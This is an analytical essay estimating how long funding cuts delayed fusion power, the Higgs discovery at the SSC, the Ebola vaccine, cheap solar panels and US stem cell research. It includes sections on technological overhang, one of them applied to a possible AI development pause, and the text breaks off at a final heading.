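No fusion power plant was operating in 2026, 28 years after the reference date. If a fully funded programme had taken twice as long as ERDA planned, 44 years instead of 22, it would have produced a demonstration reactor in 2020, and the cuts would account for six of the 28 years of delay so far. If it had taken three times as long, the reactor would have been due in 2042, and the cuts would not yet have caused any delay. Rowberg thinks that with enough money a demonstration plant could possibly have been running within the time the planners expected. The record doesn't rule that out, but the experience of the tokamaks and lasers that did receive their funding makes it unlikely.

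The evidence that funding cuts caused delay is stronger for the next experimental machine than for a power plant. ERDA's reference path scheduled an ignition test reactor for 1985, and no tokamak has yet ignited. In a 2022 compilation, updated in 2025, Samuel Wurzel and Scott Hsu track the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. The best tokamak results rose steeply from the late 1960s to the 1990s, then stopped rising when the machines planned in the 1970s had reached their limits and no larger one replaced them. This fits the view that the lack of a larger machine held the field back more than a lack of ideas did.

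Dean thinks that if the government had built the Compact Ignition Tokamak, magnetic fusion would probably have achieved ignition by 2004. He helped write the 1976 plan, so he is not a neutral judge. If the machine had started in the late 1990s and then needed 12 years longer than expected, as the laser at Livermore did, it would have ignited a plasma in about 2010. ITER is still under construction and, under its 2024 schedule, is due to burn deuterium and tritium in 2039, 29 years later. The difference could be much smaller if a private company achieves ignition before ITER, or if the compact machine would have failed. One to three decades seems a reasonable estimate of the delay for this step. Part of that delay comes from the choice to wait for a shared machine, since ITER has fallen far behind schedule even with several governments paying for it. In 2006 its partners expected a first plasma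 in 2016, and they now expect to begin research in 2034.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) has much clearer dates. It was to be an underground ring south of Dallas, 87 kilometres around, in which protons would collide at 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV). One of its main purposes was to find the Higgs boson, a particle predicted in 1964. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug roughly a quarter of the tunnel. In July 2012, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced that they had found the Higgs with a smaller collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

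At the start of the 1990s, the SSC was scheduled to begin running in late 1999. The LHC needed a little over two years of high-energy collisions to find the Higgs boson. A larger share of the SSC's collisions would have produced Higgs bosons, but its designers planned for fewer collisions a second, so two or three years seems a fair guess for it too. On that schedule, the discovery would have come in about 2002, ten years earlier than it did.

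But before Congress stopped the SSC, its estimated cost had already risen from about $5 billion to more than $11 billion, and in 1993 the Clinton administration had proposed spreading construction over about three more years. Such machines can also start late. In 1996 CERN planned to start the LHC in 2005, but physicists did not begin high-energy research with it until March 2010, partly because an electrical fault had damaged its magnets in 2008.

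| Assumption about the SSC | Research begins | Higgs found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | Late 1999 | About 2002 | 10 years |
| Schedule stretched by three years | About 2003 | About 2006 | 6 years |
| Stretched schedule, then five years late like the LHC | About 2008 | About 2011 | 1 year |

The delay was therefore probably between one and ten years, most plausibly near the middle of that range, because the SSC's original schedule no longer held by 1993 and the LHC's five-year slip includes an accident that the SSC might have avoided.

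The delay would have been longer if CERN had not gone ahead with the LHC. Its member states approved the LHC in December 1994, a year after the SSC's cancellation, and already had a tunnel for it. American physicists and money moved to CERN too. Rowberg puts the planned American contribution at $650 million over several years. The cancellation may even have helped the LHC, since European governments would have found it harder to justify a weaker machine while the Americans were building a stronger one. If Congress had cancelled the SSC later, in say 1998, there might have been neither collider in 2012.

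All these numbers refer to the Higgs. The LHC was designed for 14 TeV, about a third of the SSC's planned 40 TeV, which no collider has reached. Nobody knows whether a 40 TeV collider would have found anything that lower-energy ones can't, but if so, the delay to that discovery is still growing.

### The Ebola vaccine that waited

The Ebola researchers already had a vaccine that worked in animals when they needed money to test it in people. Scientists at Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg took a livestock virus, vesicular stomatitis virus, and replaced the gene for its surface protein with the one from Ebola. The altered virus, called rVSV-ZEBOV, triggers an immune response to Ebola without causing the disease. In 2005 Heinz Feldmann, Thomas Geisbert and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that a single injection had protected every vaccinated monkey against a dose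 of Ebola that would otherwise have killed it.

The first volunteers in a clinical trial received the vaccine in October 2014, more than nine years later. Companies saw no market for it because Ebola outbreaks were rare, small and confined to poor countries, and governments paid for little beyond laboratory work. This was not strictly a funding withdrawal, because nobody had promised the money and then taken it back, but the effect on the vaccine was much like that of a cut after a successful first stage.

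Even a well-funded team might have needed two or three of those nine years to manufacture the vaccine to clinical standards, test it for toxic effects and obtain permission for a first human trial. Canada did eventually pay a manufacturer to make clinical-grade vaccine, and in August 2014 it offered up to 1,000 doses to the World Health Organization. Researchers also used the interval for more animal studies, which made the vaccine's safety easier to judge. Subtracting the two or three years of necessary preparation leaves about six or seven in which the project was mostly idle.

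The best evidence that the wait was avoidable is that, once the money came, the vaccine went from its first trial volunteer to proof that it worked in about nine months. Thousands of people were dying in West Africa, and governments, charities and the drug company Merck all joined the effort. A trial in Guinea began in March 2015. Whenever somebody fell ill with Ebola, the researchers vaccinated that person's contacts, and the contacts' own contacts, either at once or three weeks later. By July they had reported 16 cases in the groups that had to wait and none in the groups vaccinated at once, not counting people who fell ill in the first ten days.

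Researchers could prove the vaccine worked only during an outbreak, so idle time did not necessarily mean delay. From 2006 to 2013 the strain it targets caused two recorded outbreaks, both in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The larger one, with 264 cases, came in 2007, probably too early for even a well-funded team to have the vaccine ready. If the safety trials had been finished by 2010, researchers would still have had to wait until 2014 for an outbreak in which to test it.

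A vaccine ready for emergency use could therefore have existed six or seven years earlier, but proof that it protected people could have come only about six to ten months earlier, if the trial in Guinea had begun in the summer of 2014. Those months mattered because about 10,000 people had already died in the Ebola epidemic when the trial began.

### When the gap is too small

A schedule gap is usually an upper bound on the delay because planners tend to promise early dates, so the gap includes lateness that the cut didn't cause. But the gap can understate the delay if the plan allowed generous time or if work went unusually fast after the money returned. Suppose the Ebola vaccine's inventors had published a cautious plan in 2005 for proof in humans by 2015, since vaccines often take ten years or more. The trial reported in July 2015, so the schedule gap would have been zero, even though the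 project had stood idle for most of the decade. During the emergency, researchers had done several years of normal work in nine months.

The measured delay also depends on which plan is used, because a plan written after a funder has started to economise already includes some of the delay. According to Rowberg, officials told the responsible congressional committee in 1976 that a demonstration reactor would not be ready until 2005 to 2010 at the slower pace the administration had chosen. Against that forecast, fusion is 16 to 21 years late in 2026, instead of 28. Using the SSC's stretched schedule similarly reduces its gap by three years. An analyst who wants an upper bound should use the last plan that assumed full funding.

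The gap is also not an upper limit on the delay if the technology has not yet arrived. Fusion's gap is 28 years so far, but it will be 52 years if the first demonstration plant starts in 2050, so the delay could turn out to be longer than 28 years.

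## Performance records before, during and after an interruption

Few technologies had a dated plan like ERDA's for fusion, but many have a long record of performance or cost. Analysts can fit a trend to the years before an interruption, extend it as the counterfactual, and compare it with what happened afterwards.

If progress later returns to the trend line from before the interruption, the interruption caused no lasting delay. If progress resumes at its old pace but stays below the line, the technology remains late by a fixed number of years. If performance stays flat, the delay grows by a year every year. If progress resumes at a slower pace, the delay also keeps growing, but less quickly.

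When performance grows by a steady percentage, the gap between the curve and the line converts into years:

delay = ln(performance on the extended line / actual performance) / g

Here g is the old growth rate, compounded continuously. Suppose a technology's performance used to double every two years and is now one-eighth of what the old trend implies. That gap is three doublings, so the technology is six years late.

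### How an overhang builds up

After an interruption, a technology can return to its earlier trend line only if it progresses faster than usual for a while. Overhang, the potential left unused while the technology's inputs kept improving, could allow this faster progress.

Suppose that a racing car's performance is the quality of its design multiplied by the power of its engine, and that each doubles every four years. Performance then doubles every two years. Now suppose that car designers stop work for eight years while aircraft makers keep improving the engine. Without the pause, design and engine would both have improved fourfold, raising performance from 1 to 16. Instead it is still 1, because nobody has built a new car. When somebody puts the new engine into the old design, performance jumps to 4, and this jump is the overhang. Performance is still only a quarter of what it would have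 been. It is two doublings behind, and each doubling takes two years, so the eight-year pause has delayed the car's performance by four years.

In this model, the delay equals the length of the pause multiplied by the share of the doublings that came from designers. The delay would be zero if all progress came from engines and the full eight years of the pause if none did. A sudden leap after a pause therefore does not rule out a long delay.

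### Heninger's search for precedents

Some people who study a possible pause in AI development worry about an overhang, in which chips would keep improving during the pause and developers could advance very quickly once it ended. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger looked for precedents in several hundred graphs. He used the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of them giving a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. He also used 21 case studies from an AI Impacts project on sudden jumps in technology, most of which track record performance.

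He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then a rapid return to the trend. He counted a pause only if something outside the technology had caused it, such as a war or a regulation, and counted the later surge only if better inputs had driven it. He excluded fields that had paused because their technical problems became harder, since they are weak evidence of what a deliberate halt would do. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

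The nearest match was the land speed record, the fastest speed anyone has averaged over a kilometre or a mile. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, and nobody set a new record until 1947. Significant progress resumed only in 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years and almost reached the trend line fitted to 1920–1940 before it stalled again. The important new input was the jet engine, developed for aircraft during the Second World War. Private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service, and a jet car first broke the record in 1963.

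Even this match is loose. The war ended 18 years before the surge began, and for most of those years car builders could not buy the engine they needed, so little usable potential was building up. Heninger also notes that few people spent much money on the record. If the record had mattered more to people, somebody might have built a jet car sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

Two other records look like overhang, but Heninger thinks they had internal causes. The capacity of optical fibre, measured as data rate multiplied by distance, paused and then rose quickly back to its old trend. Most new generations of fibre needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a bigger improvement. The record energy of particle accelerators grew more slowly whenever engineers had exhausted a design and faster when they found a new one, in three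 waves that began around 1930, 1945 and 1970. Congress cancelled the SSC in 1993, during the third wave. It would have far exceeded any later record, so at least some of the slowdown had an outside cause, although Heninger thinks internal factors explain the whole pattern.

American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, seemed a promising case because legal brewing and distilling stopped while industry in general improved, but he found no comparable prices from before and after. Americans drank less afterwards than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, although the Depression could also explain the drop.

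Many of the remaining series had no clear trend, and many paused and then resumed at a similar or slower pace, which means a lasting delay. AI Impacts does not report how many series paused this way or for how long.

The cases he discusses in most detail are also mainly wars and bans. A funding cut usually slows a field without stopping it, because other funders and other countries continue the work. The slowdown then appears on the graph as a bend rather than the gap a ban would leave, so a search for gaps will miss it.

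### Why technologies might not catch up

Heninger offers three explanations that he calls speculative. First, temporary bans seldom end completely, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has become poorer. After scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, they replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. Second, a ban drives away investors and talent. Investors may return quickly, but students will have chosen other careers. Third, the technology's inputs may improve more slowly if the paused technology was a main source of demand for them.

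The arguments about lost talent and lost demand for inputs apply to funding cuts as much as to bans. The argument about regulation applies less well, since a legislature can restore a budget in a single year.

One reader objected that in most technologies the obstacle is research on the technology itself, whereas in AI it may be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not AI research pauses. The post partly answers this objection by noting that AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so a pause would reduce the demand that pays for better ones. Racing cars, by contrast, account for almost none of the market for jet engines. The answer is weaker for earlier periods of AI, when video-game players paid for the graphics processors that enabled the sudden advance in neural networks in 2012.

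Another dispute concerned nuclear reactors, which became cheaper in the 1960s and then much more expensive as safety rules tightened. Heninger observes that even advocates of nuclear power expect deregulation to cut costs only about tenfold. If the trend of 1963–1966 had continued to the present, reactors would be about a million times cheaper. A reader replied that this was a clear case of overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. The reader expected slow growth while the industry rebuilt its workforce, and then faster growth, but agreed that costs could not fall a millionfold because materials set a minimum cost. Heninger answered such objections by saying that his examples resembled overhang but differed in important ways, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like it.

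Someone else suggested warships, which the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s restricted. Heninger looked up the tonnage of national fleets and found a possible overhang for the United States, perhaps one for Italy, and none for the other great powers. He then learned that the data were very unreliable, at some points off by a factor of about ten. He also thought the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

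### The cut in American solar research

Photovoltaic panels, or modules, convert sunlight directly into electricity. They offer a better test of a funding cut than Heninger's cases because yearly figures exist for both research funding and panel prices. The US government expanded photovoltaic research after the 1973 oil embargo, and Pegram's *The Federal Photovoltaics Commercialization Program* (1989) lists what the government spent. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) explains how its researchers assembled the price series. Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) reproduces an earlier edition of that series alongside the world's cumulative capacity.

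| Year | Federal photovoltaic spending (millions of 1974 dollars) | Module price (2021 dollars per watt) | World capacity to date (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 7.3 | 115.28 | 0.5 |
| 1978 | 57.0 | 44.77 | 3.5 |
| 1980 | 94.6 | 31.88 | 8.0 |
| 1981 | 80.1 | 25.49 | 12.9 |
| 1982 | 39.7 | 22.90 | 19.4 |
| 1984 | 25.0 | 17.18 | 46.7 |
| 1987 | 18.3 | 10.55 | 114 |
| 1989 | 15.1 | 10.18 | 173 |
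| 2003 | | 4.76 | 2,229 |
| 2008 | | 4.15 | 14,725 |
| 2012 | | 0.95 | 101,645 |
| 2021 | | 0.27 | 855,162 |

People often describe the cut in photovoltaic spending as larger and faster than it was. Science|Business' *How cheap solar power could have arrived decades ago* puts it at 90% in the three years after 1981. Gregory Nemet, who has written a history of solar power, says 85% "within a couple of years" in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How the U.S. lost its lead in electric vehicles and other clean energy inventions*. Both figures may refer to the wider solar budget. In Pegram's figures, photovoltaic spending fell by 69% in real terms between fiscal 1981 and 1984, and did not fall to 84% below its 1980 peak until 1988. The Reagan administration asked for a faster cut, to $27 million in fiscal 1983, about four-fifths below the 1981 budget, but Congress provided $58 million.

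Module costs had fallen fivefold between 1974 and 1981, according to Nemet's research, so slow progress did not trigger the cut. According to GAO's *Probable Impacts of Budget Reductions on the Development and Use of Photovoltaic Energy Systems* (1982), officials told Congress's auditors that the administration wanted to fund only long-term, risky research and leave the rest to industry. Pegram found that ideology was the strongest influence on how members of Congress voted on solar energy from 1975 to 1980, though those votes came before the cut. Oil prices also fell in the 1980s, however, which made solar power less valuable regardless of the research budget.

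The lost work included four of the five lines of research the programme had planned on amorphous silicon, a material for very cheap cells, and a pilot plant meant to make silicon at a quarter of the usual cost. The programme also stopped its work on market development, and in 1985 the government ended the "Block Buy" programme, through which it had bought panels under increasingly strict price requirements and standards. Morton Prince, who ran the photovoltaic programme, complained that he was losing all his best people, according to CleanTechnica's *John Perlin's Photovoltaics Miniseries #13* (2015).

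American companies did not replace the money. GAO contacted 19 firms, and fewer than 17% planned to spend more on research to make up for the cut. Five of the nine small firms were already laying off staff, ending research or considering a sale. Private money did not fill the gap in energy research more generally in later years either. Nemet and Kammen, in *US energy research and development* (2007), found large reductions in private spending since the mid-1990s.

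### The move to Japan, Germany and China

US manufacturers held about 85% of the world market for photovoltaics in 1979 and 1980. By 1982 Japan was spending $5.7 million on amorphous silicon, about twice as much as the United States was spending on its reduced budget, and Japanese companies were learning to manufacture the cells by putting them in consumer products. Nemet (2012) explains in *Solar Photovoltaics* that demand from calculators, watches, telephone relay stations and remote houses kept the industry growing from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. Buyers in these markets would pay high prices, and most of them did not depend on a government programme.

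In the 1990s Japan began to subsidise solar panels on private roofs. The payment fell to zero over ten years, so manufacturers could plan large factories. About 200,000 households had taken part when the scheme ended in 2005, according to WPR's *Circuitous path toward affordable solar energy*. Germany then guaranteed a generous price for solar electricity, and its boom enlarged the world market 30-fold. Chinese companies later took over most of the manufacturing. The United States had lost its lead well before then, and in 1990 the German company Siemens bought ARCO Solar of California, the world's largest photovoltaic company.

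### Whether the price curve shows a break

The price of modules fell by an average of 22% a year from 1975 to 1981, but by only 17% a year from 1978 to 1981. The next table extends both trends to three price levels.

| Price per watt (2021 dollars) | Actual year | Year on the 1975–1981 trend | Year on the 1978–1981 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1988 | 1985 | 1986 |
| $1 | 2012 | 1994 | 1998 |
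| $0.27 | 2021 | 1999 | 2005 |

Cheap solar power therefore looks 14 to 22 years late, but the cut probably caused less delay than that. The fall in prices was already slowing before the cut, from 27% a year in 1975–1978 to 17% in 1978–1981, even though federal spending was growing for most of that time. Steep early trends also give absurd results if extended far enough; the 1975–1981 trend implies a price of about a tenth of a cent per watt in 2021.

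The timing of the slowdown also makes it harder to attribute to the funding cut. After the cut, from 1981 to 1987, the price of photovoltaic modules still fell by 14% a year. Then it stopped falling for about three years, and from 1987 to 2003 it fell by only 5% a year. The lag between research spending and its effect on products could explain why the slowdown came late. By 1982 the federal programme had technology that might have produced modules for $2.80 a watt, when they were selling for $9 to $10. Manufacturers could have used such results for several years. Nemet adds that almost all of the 20 most important improvements in photovoltaics date from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, when American research spending was highest. That suggests the money mattered, though researchers may also have found the easiest improvements first.

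But other causes could have produced the same break. American shipments of modules fell by more than half between 1983 and 1985, and Pegram thinks changes in tax credits and fewer federal demonstration projects probably explain the loss of sales to power stations. According to Nemet, changes in industry concentration in the 1980s and 1990s also altered the relationship between prices and costs, so prices may not show exactly how fast costs fell. The later stall, from 2004 to 2008, happened because silicon became expensive and subsidies brought in customers who would pay more, not because of American research budgets. The figures come from three sources, which Our World in Data joined at 2004 and 2010, so changes around those years may be partly artificial.

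After 2008 the price fell by 19% a year until 2021, nearly as fast as in the 1970s. This looks a little like overhang. Nemet told Science|Business that engineers had basically invented the modern panel by about 1985 and that it mostly needed larger-scale production. Meanwhile, other industries had improved several of the inputs. Panel makers borrowed wire saws from tyre manufacturing and production methods from the microchip and flat-screen industries. But the price never came close to its earlier trend line, and the rapid decline began more than 25 years after the cut, when governments abroad had created a large market.

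### Price against time and price against production

Energy analysts usually plot the price of solar panels against the total capacity produced so far. This "learning curve" cannot show a delay because it contains no dates. Suppose the price starts at $100 and falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production doubles every two years in one country and, after a funding cut, every four years in another. The two learning curves are identical, with the price falling to $80, $64 and $51 at the same levels of production, but the second country reaches $51 after 12 years instead of six. Plotting price against time shows this delay.

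The solar figures behave in much the same way.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Time for world capacity to double | Fall in price per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1981 | 22% | 1.3 years | 28% |
| 1981–2001 | 7% | 3.0 years | 20% |
| 2001–2021 | 14% | 2.2 years | 28% |

Annual progress slowed by about two-thirds after 1981, mostly because capacity grew more slowly. Progress per doubling of capacity slowed much less. Some of the slower growth was inevitable, since doubling half a megawatt is easier than doubling 13 megawatts.

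A learning curve could still help to estimate the delay if production itself made solar panels cheaper. An analyst would then ask how much sooner the world could have built the same number of panels. But research may also lower the price, which leads people to buy more panels, and the graph would show price falling as total production rises in either case. Nemet attributes about a third of the fall in cost to better conversion of sunlight into electricity, which came mainly from research, especially in the public sector. He attributes most of the rest to larger factories and cheaper silicon, and finds that production-line experience contributed rather little to the fall.

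### How late solar power was

In 1982 GAO estimated that the cut might delay economical solar power by "only 4 to 7 years". Congress had set a goal of $1.40 a watt for complete systems by 1988, and most industry representatives thought they could still meet it between 1992 and 1995. Module prices had to fall by a factor of about 13 or 14, which happened only in 2011 in Gapminder's series. The forecasters were far too optimistic about solar power after the cut. Their estimate of the delay could still be right, but only if they were equally overoptimistic about solar power without the cut. They also assumed funding would stay at its 1982 level, but it fell much further.

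Estimating the delay from the missing research gives a similar figure. If federal spending had stayed at its 1980 level in real terms, the programme would have received $851 million in 1974 dollars from 1981 to 1989. It received $270 million, a shortfall equal to about six years of work at the 1980 rate. With constant effort and no research by anyone else, the delay would have been about six years. Japan and private companies shortened the delay by doing some of the missing work, but the end of federal purchases and the loss of experienced people lengthened it.

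Prices would not have stayed on their old trend even if the programme had continued. Production in 1981 was 5 megawatts, against Congress's target of 16. The Department of Energy had calculated in 1980 that it would need about $5 billion to meet the 1988 production goal, including $3.8 billion to create demand, while Congress envisaged $1.5 billion in total. Europe did not supply the demand either. Wolfgang Palz, who led the European Commission's solar research, called in 1983 for at least 900 million European Currency Units, a forerunner of the euro, to build factories and subsidise purchases, but the Commission went on spending only tens of millions a year.

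It therefore seems reasonable to estimate that the American cut delayed cheap solar power worldwide by three to ten years. Three years is plausible if foreign programmes and private firms replaced about half of the lost research. A ten-year delay would require that, without the cut, the US government would have gone beyond its old budget and bought panels on a large scale in the 1990s, bringing forward the boom that Germany started in the 2000s.

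## Researchers who lost funding compared with researchers who did not

Natural experiments can separate the effects of a funding cut from those of other changes in the same period, which is hard to do with solar prices. Several groups have studied one such experiment, the US limit on funding for human embryonic stem cell research.

### The stem cell limits of August 2001

In 1998 James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any of the more than 200 types of cell in the body. Extracting the cells destroyed the embryo, and Congress had barred federal money for research that destroyed embryos since 1995, so Thomson relied on money from a company, Geron. In August 2000 the NIH decided it could pay for research on cells that others had already extracted, and invited proposals. After George W. Bush became president, his administration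 put the proposals on hold.

On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal grants could support work only on cell lines that already existed. A cell line is a population of cells descended from one original sample. Only 21 lines qualified, according to *International Stem Cell Collaboration*, a comparison of American and British policy.

Scientists lost funding they had expected rather than existing grants, because the government had never paid for this research before. Bush's policy allowed the first federal grants for it, which came to about $24 million in 2005. Companies, charities and states could still fund work on newer lines, but laboratories with federal grants had to keep that work physically separate.

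Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They took 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list the NIH published in June 2001, and counted the later papers that cited any of them in each year from 1996 to 2007. They reasoned that anyone who continued the work would almost have to cite at least one. They then sorted the citing papers by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. They did the same for 51 core papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes.

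RNA interference is a sensible comparison for stem cell research because both were celebrated breakthroughs of 1998 in cell biology, both had American pioneers, and both had spread abroad at similar rates before 2001. No government restricted RNA interference, and stem cell researchers could not easily switch to it because its methods are so different. If American biology as a whole was losing ground to other countries, or if the attacks of September 2001 disrupted American laboratories, the effect should also appear in papers on RNA interference.

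The estimate is a ratio of two ratios. In an invented example, Americans wrote one paper for every foreign paper in both fields before 2001. Afterwards they wrote 0.9 for every foreign paper on RNA interference, but only 0.54 on stem cells. The 0.9 is the counterfactual, so American stem cell research was at 0.54 / 0.9 = 60% of its expected level. The actual calculation is a regression that also adjusts for each core paper's age and how often scientists usually cite it.

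Furman and colleagues conclude that American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level after the policy, with most of the loss in 2001–2003. The table gives their estimate for each year, and the last column converts it into months of lost work. For example, a year of output at 49% of the expected level is a loss of 51% of 12 months, or 6.1 months.

| Year | American output as a share of the expected level | Months of work lost |
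|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 49% | 6.1 |
| 2002 | 43% | 6.9 |
| 2003 | 40% | 7.2 |
| 2004 | 67% | 4.0 |
| 2005 | 74% | 3.2 |
| 2006 | 66% | 4.1 |
| 2007 | 79% | 2.5 |

By 2007 the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. Scientists at the 25 leading American research universities recovered almost completely from 2004 onwards, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists at universities without such donors depended more on federal funding. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. Americans who worked with a laboratory in Britain or Israel could use cells that their own grants could not cover.

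### Doubts about the size of the loss

The fall came suspiciously early, since most papers that appeared in 2001 came from projects begun before Bush's announcement in August. Furman and colleagues put the time between starting a project and publishing it at six months to a year. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the election of November 2000, when scientists no longer knew whether the NIH would fund their work. That uncertainty could explain some of the fall, but hardly a loss of half the year's output. The American share was also low in 1999, before the policy existed, at 64% of the expected level. It was back at 89% in 2000, and the margins of error for these early years are wide, so the 1999 dip may be due to chance.

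The result also depends on the comparison group. When Furman and colleagues compared the core stem cell papers with other papers from the same issues of the same journals, they found a loss of 46% in 2002–2003 and 22% in 2004–2007. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells instead, the loss was 36% in 2002–2003 and then disappeared. They trust this comparison least. Scientists who could not get money for human embryonic cells could turn to mouse cells, so the policy probably also affected the comparison group.

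A more basic difficulty is that the method measures American output relative to foreign output. Suppose each side would have written 100 papers without the policy. Because of the policy, Americans write 80, and foreigners see an opening and write 120. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.67, which looks like an American loss of a third, although American output fell by only a fifth and the world total did not change. Something like this may have happened. Researchers and officials in China, India and Brazil told Dominique McMahon in interviews that American reluctance had given their countries a chance to make a difference in the field.

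### From missing papers to months of delay

The months in the table add up to 34. If expected output was constant, and Americans returned to it in 2008, a result they would otherwise have reached at the end of 2007 would come 34 months late. This assumes every paper represents the same amount of progress.

Stem cell research was growing fast, however, and a growing field makes up old losses sooner. Suppose expected output grew from 1 unit in 2001 at an invented rate of 25% a year. The biggest percentage losses came when the field was small, which limits the American shortfall by the end of 2007 to 5.3 units. Americans would produce 4.8 units in 2008, so the delay is about 13 months.

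The world's delay was shorter because foreign laboratories carried on. From 2002 onwards, the data contain 1,604 American papers and 2,200 from the nine foreign countries that contributed most. Over that period American output was 59% of the expected level, so the expected number of American papers was:

1,604 / 0.59 = about 2,720

About 1,100 papers are therefore missing, which is 41% of what Americans were expected to write but only 23% of the 4,920 papers expected from all ten countries. Americans would have done about 55% of the work, so a delay of 13 to 34 months for the United States becomes 7 to 19 months for the ten countries. Including smaller countries would reduce the estimated delay further, as would any extra work foreign scientists did because the Americans were holding back.

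### A count that found no loss

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, conclude instead that, after a slow start, the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They searched a large database of journals and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34% of them, compared with 34% of papers on RNA interference and 29% of papers on other stem cell research over the same years. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, likewise report that the American contribution stayed high throughout the decade.

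The two results conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers from the first five years after Thomson's discovery, or 2% of all the papers they counted. Even if Americans had written none of those 42, the American share for the whole period would barely have changed. So a total up to 2010 can show that Americans caught up but not whether they fell behind in 2002.

Furman and colleagues' citation count is a poor measure of experiments on the cells. They counted 442 American papers that cited the core stem cell papers by the end of 2001, ten times as many papers as Vakili and colleagues found worldwide by late 2003. Most of the 442 must therefore have been reviews, commentary or research on related subjects, though they still indicate how much attention American biologists were paying to the discovery.

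Equal shares are also a questionable standard. Because Thomson made the discovery in Wisconsin, the United States might have had a larger lead than usual with full federal support.

Other comparisons by Vakili and colleagues suggest that restrictions mattered when scientists could not get around them. In the ten countries with the tightest rules, including Germany, Italy and Japan, scientists produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. These countries often banned the research outright, whoever paid for it, whereas American scientists could look for other funding. Five American states began to fund the research in 2005 or 2006. Their output rose sharply from about 2007, while output fell in states that never funded it. California accounted for 30% of American papers. But state money can't explain the start of the recovery, because the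 first state grants for research projects came only in December 2005, almost two years after American output began to improve.

The policy also affected the derivation of new cell lines much more than other work. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, separated papers on deriving new lines from papers on turning existing cells into specialised ones. American scientists did less derivation work after the announcement and recovered after 2005, but they remained productive in the other subfield throughout. One would expect this pattern from a rule that allowed grants for old lines and refused them for new ones, so it is some of the best evidence that the policy itself had an effect.

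These studies suggest that American research on the cells fell behind for a few years and then largely caught up. Research worldwide seems most likely to have been delayed by less than a year. The 19 months calculated above is a high estimate because it assumes that the field did not grow and that researchers abroad did not respond.

### After the limits were eased

In March 2009 President Obama allowed federal grants for research on human embryonic stem cell lines created after August 2001, and the NIH approved the first new lines in December. The change was limited because Congress still barred federal money for extracting cells from embryos. The NIH had also funded human embryonic stem cell research under Bush's rules, spending $88 million on it in fiscal 2008.

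Opponents of embryonic stem cell research sued, and in 2010 the government briefly had to stop funding it. Aaron Levine of the Georgia Institute of Technology surveyed several hundred American stem cell scientists that November, as Cell Press reported in *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011). They said they had put off new projects and hiring. They were more likely to report a substantial effect from the continuing uncertainty than from the halt. Some who worked with other types of cell said the uncertainty had affected them too.

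The scientists were describing their own plans, and most had reason to want the lawsuit to fail. But their answers are consistent with the decline in American papers in 2001, which came before any final decision about funding. They also suggest that researchers did not immediately regain confidence in the funding when it returned. The publication counts end in 2007 and 2010, too early to measure the effect of the easing.

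### Grants for Soviet scientists

Government funding for science collapsed along with the Soviet Union in 1991. Leading scientists left for the United States and Europe, and thousands more gave up science, according to a Carnegie Endowment working paper by Dezhina and Graham (2002). The cut affected nearly all Soviet scientists, so there was no obvious unaffected group to compare them with.

*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compares scientists who narrowly qualified for a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Shortly after the Soviet Union collapsed, the financier George Soros paid for grants to more than 28,000 scientists, using a formula to decide who was eligible. Scientists just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise much alike, so those who missed out are a good guide to how the recipients would have done without the money. Economists call this method a regression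 discontinuity.

The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cut-off and made them significantly more likely to stay in science. These effects lasted for years. Ganguli notes that grants usually have little measurable effect in countries where research is well funded, and attributes the difference to how little money Soviet scientists had. The first grant after a collapse may pay for the only working equipment in a laboratory, or keep the recipient from taking a job in trade.

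This evidence concerns restoring funding, and it covers only scientists near the cut-off. Grants may have made less difference to the most distinguished scientists, who might have found support abroad without Soros, and to the least productive, who might have published little even with a grant. Publications are also an uncertain measure of Soviet research. In the 2011 working-paper version, Ganguli tracked scientists through the Web of Science, an international index of journals. If a grant helped someone publish in an indexed journal, the paper would count as new research even if the work would otherwise have appeared in a local journal outside the index. Still, the result suggests that another funder can prevent much of the damage from a funding collapse at low cost, if it acts before people leave.

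### Laboratories waiting for a renewal

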